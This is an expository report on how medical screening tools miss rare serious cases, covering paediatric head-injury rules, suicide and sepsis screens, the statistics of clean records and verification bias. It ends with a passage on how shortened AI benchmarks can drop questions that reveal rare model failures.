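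CATCH doesn't exclude children with bleeding disorders, so an exclusion doesn't explain why it missed this boy. He had vomited and was drowsy. CATCH uses repeated vomiting to decide whether the rule applies to a child, but at that time none of its questions covered it. Its developers have since added one. Most of the other injuries that CATCH missed among the 18,913 children also involved vomiting or changes in mental state. PECARN does exclude children with bleeding disorders, but two of its questions would have flagged this boy.

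### What happened to the excluded children

Borland and colleagues studied the 981 alert children who arrived more than 24 hours after their injury. Eight of them (0.8%) had an important brain injury and two needed surgery. The rate was also 0.8% among the 18,913 children who came within 24 hours. Scans showed injuries in 3.8% of the late arrivals and 1.3% of the others, but doctors scanned late arrivals more than twice as often, which gave them more chances to find small injuries. Parents may also be more likely to bring a child in late if the symptoms have lasted or got worse.

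The warning signs were familiar. Swelling on the scalp away from the forehead raised the odds of a visible injury 19-fold, and a suspected dent in the skull was also a strong sign.

Vajna De Pava, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *Multicentre study found no increased risk of clinically important brain injuries*, studied 5,981 children in northern Italy and found no link between late arrival and important injuries. They concluded that doctors could use the same rules for late arrivals, but only 243 of the children had come late. At the Australasian rate, about two of those would have had an important injury, so the study could have missed anything but a very large difference. The two studies agree about important injuries and differ mainly on whether the extra findings on scans call for more caution.

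Bressan and colleagues followed 103 children with bleeding disorders from the Australasian study and found one bleed inside the skull, in the boy described above. After adding 230 children from the PECARN study, they counted three bleeds among 333 children, or 0.9%. All three children with bleeds had symptoms when they arrived or soon afterwards, and all had warning signs on PECARN's list.

The low rate does not show that a bleeding disorder is harmless, because these children had milder accidents than the others. Their parents learn to bring them in after even a small bump. The risk also differs between disorders, and earlier studies suggest that it is highest in severe haemophilia. One of those studies reported five children who had bleeds but no symptoms at first. Bressan and colleagues therefore recommend deciding whom to scan based on the disorder, the accident and the symptoms, and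 observing the other children.

There is less evidence on shunts. *Mild traumatic brain injury in children with ventricular shunts* (2020) covers the 35 children in the Australasian study who had a shunt. One of them (2.9%) had an important brain injury, compared with 1.4% of children without shunts, and none of the children with shunts needed surgery. With so few children, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower with a shunt to 7 points higher. An American study of 98 children with shunts also found one important injury. *Scandinavian guidelines for initial management of minor and moderate head trauma* nonetheless recommends observing children with shunts for at least six hours, even if they have no specific symptoms.

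The more visible downside of excluding children with shunts or bleeding disorders was extra scanning. Doctors in Australia and New Zealand scanned 49% of children with shunts and 30% of those with bleeding disorders, compared with about 10% of other children. In the American study, doctors scanned 81% of children with bleeding disorders.

Child abuse is a more worrying gap. Nigrovic and Kuppermann point out that none of the three rules was designed to identify it. CATCH excludes suspected cases, while CHALICE treats suspected abuse as a reason to scan. Babl and colleagues' comparison included an 18-month-old girl with an unexplained injury, suspected abuse and a bleed that had shifted her brain. She had none of the warning signs CATCH checks for, so a doctor who forgot that CATCH excludes suspected abuse might have cleared her. CHALICE flagged her because of the suspected abuse, and PECARN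 because of swelling on the side of her head.

CATCH applies only to children who already have certain symptoms, which may be the riskiest entry condition. About 14,400 of the Australasian children had none of those symptoms. Roughly 110 of the 251 brain injuries visible on scans in the group of 18,913 were in children CATCH does not cover, although the definitions of a visible injury differ slightly.

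*Comparison of predictive tools for management of paediatric mild TBI* (Wickbom, Thornberg and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem among 3,012 children at 16 emergency departments in Sweden and Norway. The CATCH rule applied to 31% of them. Three children had the outcome CATCH is meant to predict, and none of the three met its entry conditions. Two of them needed surgery, and CATCH's questions would have flagged both if doctors had ignored the entry conditions. Wickbom and colleagues call this "a potentially dangerous oversight".

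Whether an exclusion is dangerous depends largely on what doctors do when the rule does not apply. Excluding children with reduced consciousness did little harm because those children get a scan anyway. Excluding trivial injuries also seems safe. Studies of children who arrive late, have bleeding disorders or have shunts are mostly reassuring, provided doctors keep looking for the usual warning signs, but too few children with shunts have been studied to be sure. CATCH's symptom requirement is more dangerous because it leaves out children who seem well, and a hurried doctor could easily take "the rule does not apply" to mean "no scan needed".

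### How the choice of outcome changes sensitivity

A screen's sensitivity depends on which cases count as dangerous. Wickbom and colleagues compared the rules on two outcomes: a significant injury on a scan (excluding simple skull fractures), and brain surgery or intensive care for the brain injury. The PECARN figures here use the right list for each child's age.

| Outcome | PECARN | CATCH | CHALICE |
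|---|---|---|---|
| Significant injury on a scan (27 children) | 25 caught (93%) | 21 caught (78%) | 22 caught (81%) |
| Surgery or intensive care (2 children) | 1 caught (50%) | 2 caught (100%) | 2 caught (100%) |

PECARN ranks first on one outcome and last on the other. The second row includes only two children, so it is no evidence that PECARN is worse at finding children who need surgery. In the larger Australasian comparison, PECARN identified all 24 children who needed surgery, while CATCH identified 23 and CHALICE 22.

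In the Australasian data, CATCH's sensitivity depended on the outcome used. It caught 96% of the children who needed surgery but only 88% of those with a brain injury visible on a scan. A child with a small bleed may have few symptoms, so a broader definition of danger often includes cases that are harder to spot. PECARN's sensitivity was above 99% for both outcomes, partly because it flags so many children.

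Wickbom and colleagues found that PECARN's list for older children caught 74% of significant injuries, partly because they applied it to all 3,012 children, including babies, to compare every tool on the same group. The list missed seven of the 27 significant injuries, but five of those seven were in children under two, for whom doctors should use PECARN's other list.

Only the Scandinavian guideline caught all 27 injuries. It called for a scan, observation or admission for 59% of the children, compared with 22% for CHALICE. One of the researchers had helped write the guideline.

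The child needing surgery whom PECARN missed was 25 months old. She had fallen backwards onto a wooden bench, and a doctor could feel the fracture in her skull. PECARN includes that sign only for children under two, so she was about a month too old to be flagged by it. The Scandinavian guideline treats signs of a skull fracture as high-risk in children of any age.

PECARN also has no question about seizures after the injury, even though they substantially raise the risk that a scan will show brain damage. Nigrovic and Kuppermann think seizures were probably too rare in the original study to be included, and that the question about loss of consciousness already covered many of them. They still advise doctors to scan readily after a seizure. Statistical selection also dropped a rare but worrying sign from the sepsis checklist.

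### Doctors' judgement as a backstop

A doctor who can feel a skull fracture in a child who has just turned two is unlikely to send the child home because of her age. In *Accuracy of Clinician Practice Compared With Three Head Injury Decision Rules*, Babl, Oakley and colleagues (2018) measured how well doctors' own decisions worked in the same group of 18,913 children. They counted a child as flagged if doctors ordered a scan during the emergency visit.

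| Method | Important injuries flagged, of 160 | Children flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 158 (98.8%) | 8.3% |
| PECARN | 159 (99.4%) | 46.6% |
| CATCH (all seven questions) | 147 (91.9%) | 30.2% |
| CHALICE | 148 (92.5%) | 22.0% |

The doctors caught almost as many injuries as PECARN and more than the other two rules, while flagging far fewer children than any of the three rules. Babl and colleagues concluded that the rules had little potential to improve accuracy in these hospitals and might lead to more scans.

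The comparison favours the doctors in some ways. They could watch a child for several hours before deciding, whereas the researchers applied the rules to the first examination. Most kinds of injury counted as important only if they showed up on a scan, so an injury in a child who was never scanned would usually not count as a miss. The follow-up calls reduce this problem, since a serious injury would probably have been discovered later.

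Nigrovic and Kuppermann raise two further objections. First, doctors had to record the answers to all the rules' questions, and the rules were already well known, so the doctors' judgement was probably not independent of the rules. Second, the hospitals were busy children's centres with experienced staff. Kuppermann led the development of the PECARN rule and has an interest in defending it, but these concerns are reasonable. Rules may be more useful where doctors scan more. Babl and colleagues cite a hospital with a high scanning rate where introducing PECARN reduced scans, and another with a low rate where it made no difference.

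Doctors' judgement also holds up well elsewhere in medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that compared rules with doctors' judgement on the same patients. The studies covered 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures and appendicitis, and made 46 comparisons:

- In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases. In nine of these, the rule cleared more patients.
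- In eight, the rule missed more. In two of these, it also raised fewer false alarms.
- In two, the rule missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than doctors did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the differences mostly reflect how cautious each method is. In one study of 8,138 patients with a possible blood clot in the lungs, doctors identified 71% of those who had a clot and cleared 67% of all patients as low-risk. A rule called PERC identified 96% of those with a clot but cleared only 24% of all patients.

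Sanders and colleagues were concerned about possible bias in 27 of the 31 studies in their review, and about half the studies did not report how experienced the doctors were. Only one study concerned children's head injuries. Sanders and colleagues also treated rules and judgement as alternatives, although in practice a doctor can use a rule and still overrule it.

This kind of safeguard works only if someone competent examines the patient and is free to ignore the rule. Nigrovic and Kuppermann note that doctors develop this judgement by treating many children with head injuries, but only a minority of injured American children go to a specialist children's hospital. The best evidence for doctors' judgement therefore comes from hospitals that don't treat most of these children.

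## Questions cut from a form: suicide and sepsis screening

Unlike the head-injury rules, which can miss children because of their entry conditions, other screens miss patients because an item was cut. Two examples are a depression questionnaire that has a version without its question on suicidal thoughts, and a sepsis score that researchers cut down to three signs.

### The depression questionnaire and its short forms

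The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, is the most widely used depression screen in general practice. Patients rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 10 or more out of 27 usually counts as positive. Item 9 is about "thoughts that you would be better off dead" or of hurting yourself.

Gómez-Gómez, Benítez and colleagues (2023), in *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression*, describe two shorter versions of the PHQ-9. The PHQ-8 drops item 9 and keeps the rest, including the cut-off of 10. The PHQ-2 keeps only the first two questions, on low mood and loss of interest or pleasure, and usually has a cut-off of 3 out of 6.

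Even the full PHQ-9 relies on a total score. A patient who thinks about death nearly every day but has no other symptoms scores 3, far below the cut-off. Item 9, which asks about such thoughts, helps this patient only if the clinic also stops to assess anyone who answers it above zero, whatever their total.

The usual accuracy figures would not measure what the PHQ-8 loses. Gómez-Gómez and colleagues compared the three versions with a diagnostic interview for depression in 2,579 Spanish patients, and all three identified depression reasonably well. But depression was the only outcome, and the researchers tested each version on a different third of the patients. They therefore did not count the people with suicidal thoughts whom a shorter version would have cleared.

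### How many people the short forms miss

Bauer, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics, Management, and Depression Outcomes of Primary Care Patients*, used a registry of 11,015 adults at more than 100 community health centres in Washington State. They found that 45.2% of these adults reported suicidal thoughts on item 9. Of those who did, 5.4%, about 270 people, did not have substantial symptoms of depression on the other eight questions. Spottswood, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, report that the PHQ-2 would have missed only 2.2% of the patients who gave the highest answer to item 9.

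These patients were unusual because their doctors had already referred them for mental health care. Most of those with suicidal thoughts had many other symptoms that the remaining questions could detect. Depression screening misses far more people in general hospitals. *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk* covers 727 adults on medical and surgical wards, 116 of whom were at risk of suicide according to dedicated questionnaires. Spottswood and colleagues also cite a study of hospitalised patients aged 10 to 21.

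| Patients | How researchers identified suicide risk | Share of those at risk without a positive result for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Adults referred for mental health care | Item 9 | 5.4% |
| Adults on medical and surgical wards | Dedicated questionnaires | 31.0% |
| Hospitalised patients aged 10 to 21 | Suicide screening | 60.5% |

Some of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured risk. One of the questionnaires used on the adult wards counts any past suicide attempt, however long ago, while item 9 covers only the past two weeks.

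Keeping item 9 would not have solved the problem on those wards either, because 73 of the 116 patients at risk (62.9%) had answered no to it.

### Redundant questions and only routes

A question is redundant if the remaining questions flag almost everyone it would have flagged. Item 9 was close to redundant for the patients in Washington State, but a direct question about suicide may have been the only way to find some of the patients on the hospital wards. A clinic therefore has to test a shortened form on the kind of patients it treats.

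Suicidal thoughts may also come up outside the form, if a patient mentions them or a doctor asks. Clinics should not rely on this too heavily. In an older study that Spottswood and colleagues cite, primary care doctors discussed suicide with only 36% of their depressed patients.

The order of the questions can have the same effect as a cut. CANMAT, a Canadian network that publishes depression guidelines, recommends starting with the PHQ-2 and giving the PHQ-9 only to patients who score 2 or more. The two steps together find about as much depression as the PHQ-9 alone, with fewer false alarms. But a patient with suicidal thoughts who scores below 2 on the PHQ-2 will not reach item 9, which asks about those thoughts.

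The health system for American military veterans avoids this with one extra question. According to *Implementation of collaborative care for depression in VA HIV clinics*, staff first ask three questions, the two from the PHQ-2 and item 9, then use a dedicated suicide scale if the answer to item 9 is positive.

### The case for cutting item 9

The main argument against item 9 is that it raises too many false alarms. Gómez-Gómez and colleagues write that the PHQ-8 omits it because studies had found it inaccurate for judging suicide risk, especially in patients outside psychiatry. In a study of 841 patients by Na, Yaramala and colleagues, item 9 flagged 41.1%, while the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a dedicated suicide-risk questionnaire, flagged 13.4%. Even if item 9 had caught everyone the Columbia scale flagged, two-thirds of its alarms would have been false by that standard. The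 researchers published a correction in 2023, *Corrigendum to "The PHQ-9 item 9 based screening for suicide risk"*, so the exact figures call for some caution.

The wording probably explains many of the false alarms. Spottswood and colleagues point out that item 9 combines wanting to be dead with hurting oneself, and includes no direct question about wanting to kill oneself. An old or seriously ill person may often think about death without being suicidal.

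Item 9 also misses people. Chung, Hanley and colleagues, in *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item*, compared it with the Columbia scale in outpatients with mood disorders. Item 9 flagged 74.7% of the patients the Columbia scale flagged, and only 27.5% of its positive results agreed with that scale.

These are good reasons to replace item 9 with a better question, but weaker reasons not to ask about suicide at all. Better questions don't have to take long. Spottswood and colleagues describe a hospital study in which nurses added four questions about suicide to the PHQ-9. This took two minutes if the answers were negative and four if any was positive.

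Whether to ask every patient about suicide is still controversial. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends depression screening for all adults in primary care, but in 2014 it found too little evidence to recommend for or against suicide screening for people without a mental health diagnosis. Spottswood and colleagues recommend asking patients who have a mental health or substance use problem or take psychiatric medication.

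### A short screen made of direct questions

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, or ASQ, has the opposite design to the PHQ-8. It has four yes-or-no questions, and one yes is enough to flag the patient. Three cover the past week or few weeks: whether the patient has wished to be dead, felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead, or thought about killing themselves. The fourth is whether the patient has ever tried to kill themselves. After any yes, staff ask whether the patient is having thoughts of killing themselves right now, and the answer determines how urgently staff respond.

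*Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (Scudder, Rosin and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers chose the questions for a four-question suicide screen. They tested 17 candidates on 524 emergency patients aged 10 to 21 and judged the results against a much longer questionnaire on suicidal thoughts. The candidates also covered depression, hopelessness, substance abuse and social isolation. The final four questions identified 96.9% of the patients the longer questionnaire flagged and cleared 87.6% of the others.

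The developers cut 13 questions and lost very little. The four that remained were all about death or suicide. Statistical selection often drops questions about rare severe cases, but it kept these because suicide risk was the outcome the developers were trying to predict. The PHQ-2 has two questions about mood because it is meant to find depression.

The 96.9% figure measures agreement with another questionnaire, though, so it is weak evidence of what patients went on to do. DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, followed 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18 at a children's emergency department in Baltimore. From 2013 to 2016, nurses used the ASQ mainly for children who came with psychiatric or behavioural problems. In 2017 and 2018, they used it for nearly everyone aged 10 or over.

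The ASQ flagged 2,241 patients, of whom 1,229 (54.8%) had come to hospital for something other than suicidal thoughts or behaviour. DeVylder and colleagues conclude that the hospital's standard procedures would not have detected the risk in these patients. This is probably an overestimate, because 784 of them were from the first period, when most of the children screened had psychiatric or behavioural problems, and a doctor might well have asked some of them about suicide anyway. The other 445, from the period of universal screening, are better evidence for the ASQ, since many had come about a physical illness or injury.

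Of the 1,162 patients who had come to hospital because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 150 (12.9%) also screened negative on the ASQ. DeVylder and colleagues give the figure as 14.8% because they divided by the 1,012 who screened positive. Some of those who screened negative may no longer have had suicidal thoughts, or may not have wanted to talk about them. A nurse who relied on the ASQ alone would have ignored their reason for coming to hospital.

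DeVylder and colleagues then checked who returned to the same department with a suicide-related problem within three months.

| What counted as a warning | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the first visit | 48.5% | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| ASQ | 76.5% | 85.1% | 99.7% |
| Either | 80.2% | 84.1% | 99.8% |

The negative predictive values again do not reflect a large difference in the share of cases found. The ASQ's sensitivity was well below 96.9%, and during universal screening it was only 60.0%. A lower figure is not surprising, since some patients may have become suicidal only after the first visit. About 95% of the patients the ASQ flagged did not return with a suicide-related problem within three months, although they may have gone to another hospital or received help.

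### Comparing the ASQ with item 9

Two studies from 2025 gave both screens to the same people. In *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth*, Fatima, Prichett and colleagues (2025) screened 309 patients aged 11 to 24 at a diabetes clinic. The ASQ flagged 34 of them, and item 9 also flagged 19 of those 34 (55.9%).

Most of the gap came from the ASQ's question about past attempts. When the researchers left it out, item 9 caught 91.7% of the patients with type 1 diabetes whom the ASQ flagged and 85.7% of those with type 2. These percentages imply that item 9 found 17 of the 19 patients who reported recent suicidal thoughts. It missed 15 patients in all, 13 of whom had reported only a past attempt.

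Whether it was dangerous to miss those 13 is debatable. A past attempt is a recognised risk factor, but anyone who has made one will answer yes for life, and one patient flagged by the question about past attempts had no current or recent suicidal thoughts. A clinic looking for people in immediate danger would lose little by using item 9, but one that also wants to know about long-term risk needs the question about past attempts.

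Spaderna, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated rate of suicide risk in individuals with opioid use disorder*, found a similar gap among 121 adults. The ASQ flagged 30.6% of them and item 9 flagged 12.4%. A third question, about "thoughts of actually hurting yourself", flagged only 4.1%, so small changes in wording can greatly affect how many people a question flags. Nobody reported current thoughts of killing themselves at the first screening or at two later visits.

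Screening every patient also creates work. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* (Cotter, Noor and colleagues, 2026) describes the first year of using the ASQ for all patients aged 12 or over at a medical centre in the southeastern United States. Staff carried out about 77,000 screens and flagged about 2,700 patients, or seven to eight a day. On medical wards, each flagged patient needed a psychiatric consultation, and those with current suicidal thoughts also needed constant observation.

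Follow-up can also be slow. At the diabetes clinic, a psychologist or social worker saw 33 of the 34 flagged patients the same day, but only 18 saw an outpatient mental health professional within a month.

### What is known about deaths

There is much less evidence about deaths. Three of the young people in the Baltimore study died by suicide, and two of them had screened positive on the ASQ. The estimated risk of suicide was 4.5 times as high after a positive screen as after a negative one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 49.6, so the true risk could have been lower after a positive screen. All three had been screened in the first period, and none of the 10,337 patients screened in the second died by suicide during an average follow-up of one year, although the researchers could count only deaths within the state.

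Item 9 helps identify people at higher risk of suicide, but it is far from a complete test. American outpatients who reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm were about five times as likely to die by suicide in the following year as those who reported none. However, *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies that had checked suicide screens against later suicides, and only one was in primary care. The reviewers looked for a sensitivity of at least 80%, and either item 9's sensitivity or the lower end of its confidence interval was below that.

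These studies show that some forms miss people with suicidal thoughts, but not how many of those people later died because nobody asked. None of the studies compared deaths in clinics that asked about suicide with deaths in clinics that did not.

### Sepsis: from six organs to three signs

Doctors measure organ failure in sepsis with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores six organ systems. It needs laboratory results, including blood oxygen, platelets (which help blood clot), bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble) and creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble). These results take time, and some hospitals cannot get them at all.

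In 2016, an international group introduced a quick version called qSOFA, which a doctor can complete at the bedside. It gives one point for each of three signs: at least 22 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state. Two points count as a positive result. *A Screening Tool to Predict Sepsis in Patients With Suspected Infection* (Oi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) explains that the group recommended qSOFA because it best predicted death in hospital among patients with suspected infections outside intensive care.

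Predicting death is a different task from finding sepsis early. By the time a patient has two of the three signs, the illness may be well advanced. *Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings* (Tong and Deng, 2026) pooled studies from 14 low- and middle-income countries and found that qSOFA had a sensitivity of only 51% and a specificity of 83%. The AUC barely reflects this low sensitivity. It was 0.74 for qSOFA and 0.75 for the full SOFA score, though these figures come from different sets of studies. Tong and Deng advise against using qSOFA as the only screen.

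qSOFA also performs poorly in richer countries. Askim, Moser and colleagues (2017), in *Poor performance of quick-SOFA (qSOFA) score in predicting severe sepsis and mortality*, studied 1,535 patients who arrived with infections at a Norwegian emergency department. The hospital already sorted patients by urgency, based on their symptoms and vital signs.

| Method | Severe sepsis cases flagged, of 108 | Deaths within 7 days flagged, of 26 | All patients flagged |
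|---|---|---|---|
| qSOFA | 33 | 4 | 59 |
| The hospital's two most urgent categories | 92 | 16 | 718 |

The hospital's own system found 59 more cases of severe sepsis but raised about 600 more false alarms, roughly ten for each extra case. That may be reasonable if a false alarm means an earlier examination, but a hospital cannot treat nearly half its patients with infections as emergencies without delaying care for other patients.

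qSOFA missed most of the deaths as well, even though predicting death was its original purpose. Askim and colleagues used measurements taken on arrival, and some patients may have developed the signs later. They mention another study in which qSOFA did better when researchers used each patient's worst score during the emergency visit. But the Norwegian result was not a fluke. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of qSOFA, SIRS and NEWS*, pooled 26 studies of patients with sepsis or suspected sepsis and compared how well three scores predicted death. SIRS is an older checklist based on temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells, and NEWS is the early warning score for hospital patients described earlier.

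| Score | Sensitivity for death | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| qSOFA | 46% | 82% |
| NEWS | 73% | 52% |
| SIRS | 82% | 24% |

qSOFA had the best overall accuracy of the three. A high score is a good reason to worry about a patient, but a low one is a poor reason to stop looking. SIRS has the opposite problem, since it flags about three-quarters of the patients who survive. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that a sepsis screen should still favour sensitivity, because delayed treatment costs much more than unnecessary antibiotics.

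The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to improve sepsis care, reached a similar conclusion in its 2021 guidelines. According to Oi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend against using qSOFA alone to screen for sepsis and favour SIRS, NEWS or a related early warning score.

Among Oi and colleagues' own patients, 75 people with suspected infections at two Japanese hospitals, 48 had sepsis, and qSOFA missed 16 of them. Many of the 16 had pneumonia. Some were breathing fast but had normal blood pressure and a clear mind, so they scored only one point, for their breathing, and fell below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to one point would flag these patients but also cause more false alarms.

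Others had too little oxygen in their blood. The full SOFA score measures oxygen but qSOFA does not, so lowering the qSOFA cut-off will not help a patient who has none of its three remaining signs. The same applies to a patient whose kidneys or liver are failing. Laboratory results may be the only way to diagnose these patients. The harm from dropping these measurements depends on whether the doctor still orders the tests after a low score.

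Oi and colleagues combined qSOFA with a blood test for lactate, which rises when tissues do not get enough oxygen. Sensitivity rose from 66.7% to 87.5% and specificity fell from 100% to 81.4%, so the combination found 10 more cases and raised 5 false alarms. The gain would probably be smaller elsewhere, because the study was small and the researchers chose the lactate cut-off that worked best in the same patients.

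## What a record without misses can prove

In the Australasian head-injury study, the PECARN rule for children under two caught all 38 of the important injuries it covered. This does not prove that the rule catches every injury, because a screen that misses a few per cent of cases can easily catch 38 in a row. The strength of the evidence depends on how many severe cases the researchers had and how thoroughly they looked for misses. AI developers have the same problem when a model passes all its safety tests.

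### The rule of three

Suppose a screen misses each severe case with probability *m*, independently of the others. Its chance of catching all *n* cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so:

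*m* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a screen misses none of *n* severe cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence that it is no higher. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, many of whom were then reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. They advised using it only for more than 30 cases.

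For 38 cases, the rule gives a miss rate of up to 7.9%. The exact figure is 7.6%, so the sensitivity could be as low as 92.4%. But Babl and colleagues report a lower limit of 90.7% because they used a two-sided interval.

| Type of 95% limit | Chance of a clean record at the limit | Highest plausible miss rate | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 5% | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| Two-sided | 2.5% | 9.3% | 90.7% |

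A one-sided limit uses the whole 5% allowance for error on the possibility that the screen is worse than the limit, while a two-sided interval reserves half of it for the possibility that the screen is better than the interval's upper end. After a record without misses, the upper end is already 100%, so that half goes unused and the lower limit is lower than it needs to be. The two-sided version of the rule is about 3.7/*n*.

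Neither limit is a best guess. A screen that misses 2% of cases would catch all 38 about 46% of the time, and one that misses 5% would do so about 14% of the time. Drug regulators also use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such effects look more common than they are.

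A screen that missed a case can have stronger evidence of its sensitivity than one that missed none. PECARN's list for older children missed one of 98 injuries, but its lower confidence limit for sensitivity is 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for the screen with the perfect record. In the Scandinavian study, the guideline that caught all 27 significant injuries had a lower limit of 87.2%.

The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose a screen has caught all 300 severe cases so far, but only three involved a particular rare hazard. The miss rate for all severe cases is probably below 1%, but for the rare hazard it could be as high as 63%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, however, that adding up separate upper limits for many hazards gives an overly pessimistic total, since the true rates are unlikely all to be at their limits.

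### How many severe cases it takes

Researchers can also use the rule in reverse to plan a study. To show that a screen misses fewer than 1% of severe cases, they need about 300 severe cases with no misses. The number of people they must follow to find that many cases depends on the base rate. The table uses base rates of 1.4%, the share of children in the Australasian study who had an important brain injury, and 1 in 10,000.

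| Miss rate to rule out | Severe cases, with no miss | People at a base rate of 1.4% | People at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 2,100 | 300,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 4,300 | 600,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 21,000 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 214,000 | 30 million |

These figures are minimums. With one miss, the 1% row requires about 470 cases instead of 300. Even a screen that misses one case in 200 would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss.

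Babl and colleagues aimed to include 50 injured children under two. If the rule missed none of them, the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity would be 93%. They first planned to enrol 10,000 children, then doubled the target when they found that only a quarter of their patients were under two. They still had only 38 injured children under two to whom the rule applied.

In *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) tested PECARN's rules at six American hospitals. They required a measured sensitivity of at least 95% and a one-sided lower limit above 99.5% for the negative predictive value. They calculated that 55 injured children would be enough to test the sensitivity. A rule could miss two of those 55 and still meet the sensitivity requirement, although its true miss rate might be as high as 11%.

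The second requirement is easier to meet, though it sounds strict. The researchers expected the rule for older children to clear 59% of patients. If 1% of patients have an important injury, the rule could miss nearly 30% of the injuries and still have a negative predictive value of 99.5%. But they expected 146 injured older children and 57 injured younger ones, enough to show that the miss rates were no higher than about 2% and 5%, respectively, if no injuries were missed. They took nearly five years, including a pause for the pandemic, to enrol just over 20,000 children with head injuries. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% for a hazard with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 times as many people.

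It takes less work to collect 300 known severe cases and check whether the screen would have flagged them, because measuring sensitivity doesn't require harmless cases. But the known cases may be the ones that were easiest to spot.

### Misses that nobody counts

The rule of three assumes that the researchers would have noticed every miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long.

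Studies lose track of some patients. Babl and colleagues could not reach the families of 2,240 children. If two of those children were under two years old and had important injuries that the rule would have missed, its perfect record in that age group would drop to 38 out of 40, or 95%. There is no sign that this happened, and a seriously injured child would probably have returned to hospital. But with so few severe cases, losing track of a few patients who have serious injuries can affect the result more than including thousands who don't.

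Harm may also appear where a study doesn't look for it. In the neck-injury comparison, Lee and colleagues relied on telephone calls and the records of the hospital that first treated each child. They acknowledge that they may have missed some injuries. The Baltimore suicide study counted return visits only to the same emergency department.

The largest gap is often that cleared cases don't get the definitive test, a problem known as verification bias. Only 10.5% of the Australasian children had a CT scan. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels, and the researchers relied on follow-up for the other 74.

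Verification bias usually makes a screen look more sensitive than it is. The invented screen at the start of this report flagged 12 of 20 dangerous cases and cleared the other eight, along with 7,984 harmless ones. Suppose researchers fully examine every flagged case but only 400 of the cleared ones. Those 400 have a 66% chance of including none of the eight misses, which would make the sensitivity appear to be 100% instead of 60%. If they include one miss, and the researchers leave out everyone they did not examine, the sensitivity appears to be 12 out of 13, or 92%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns against leaving out unexamined people for this reason.

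Researchers can try to correct the figure by counting each miss they find as 20, since they examined one in 20 of the cleared cases. But one miss then gives a sensitivity of 12 out of 32, or 37.5%, while no misses still gives 100%. Neither is close to 60%. The full title of *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* calls such corrections "inadequate when there are few false negatives", which is the usual situation with rare severe cases.

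### Why short AI benchmarks say little about rare failures

AI developers test language models, the systems behind chatbots, on fixed sets of questions called benchmarks. Running a long benchmark on every version of a model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to shorten benchmarks. Two early projects were *tinyBenchmarks*, by Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), and metabench.

One method borrows item response theory from school testing. Researchers collect the answers of many models to the full benchmark and use them to estimate each question's difficulty *b* and discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model of ability *θ* then answers correctly with probability:

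*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The researchers keep the questions that reveal most about ability. They give only these to a new model, estimate its ability, and use the formula to predict its score on the full benchmark. Another method groups questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, then keeps one from each group and weights it by the group's size. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the model taking the test and its discrimination is high.

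These methods work for average scores because a model's results on similar questions tend to match. A model that solves one hard algebra problem will probably solve similar ones, so asking all of them adds little information.

The same logic removes questions about rare failures. In item response theory, the information a question provides about ability is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the probability of a correct answer. With equal discrimination, a question that a model answers correctly half the time provides about 250 times as much information as one it answers correctly 999 times in 1,000. If strong and weak models fail a question about equally often, its discrimination is low, which also reduces the information it provides. Such a question may be faulty, or it may expose a weakness that greater ability does not fix.

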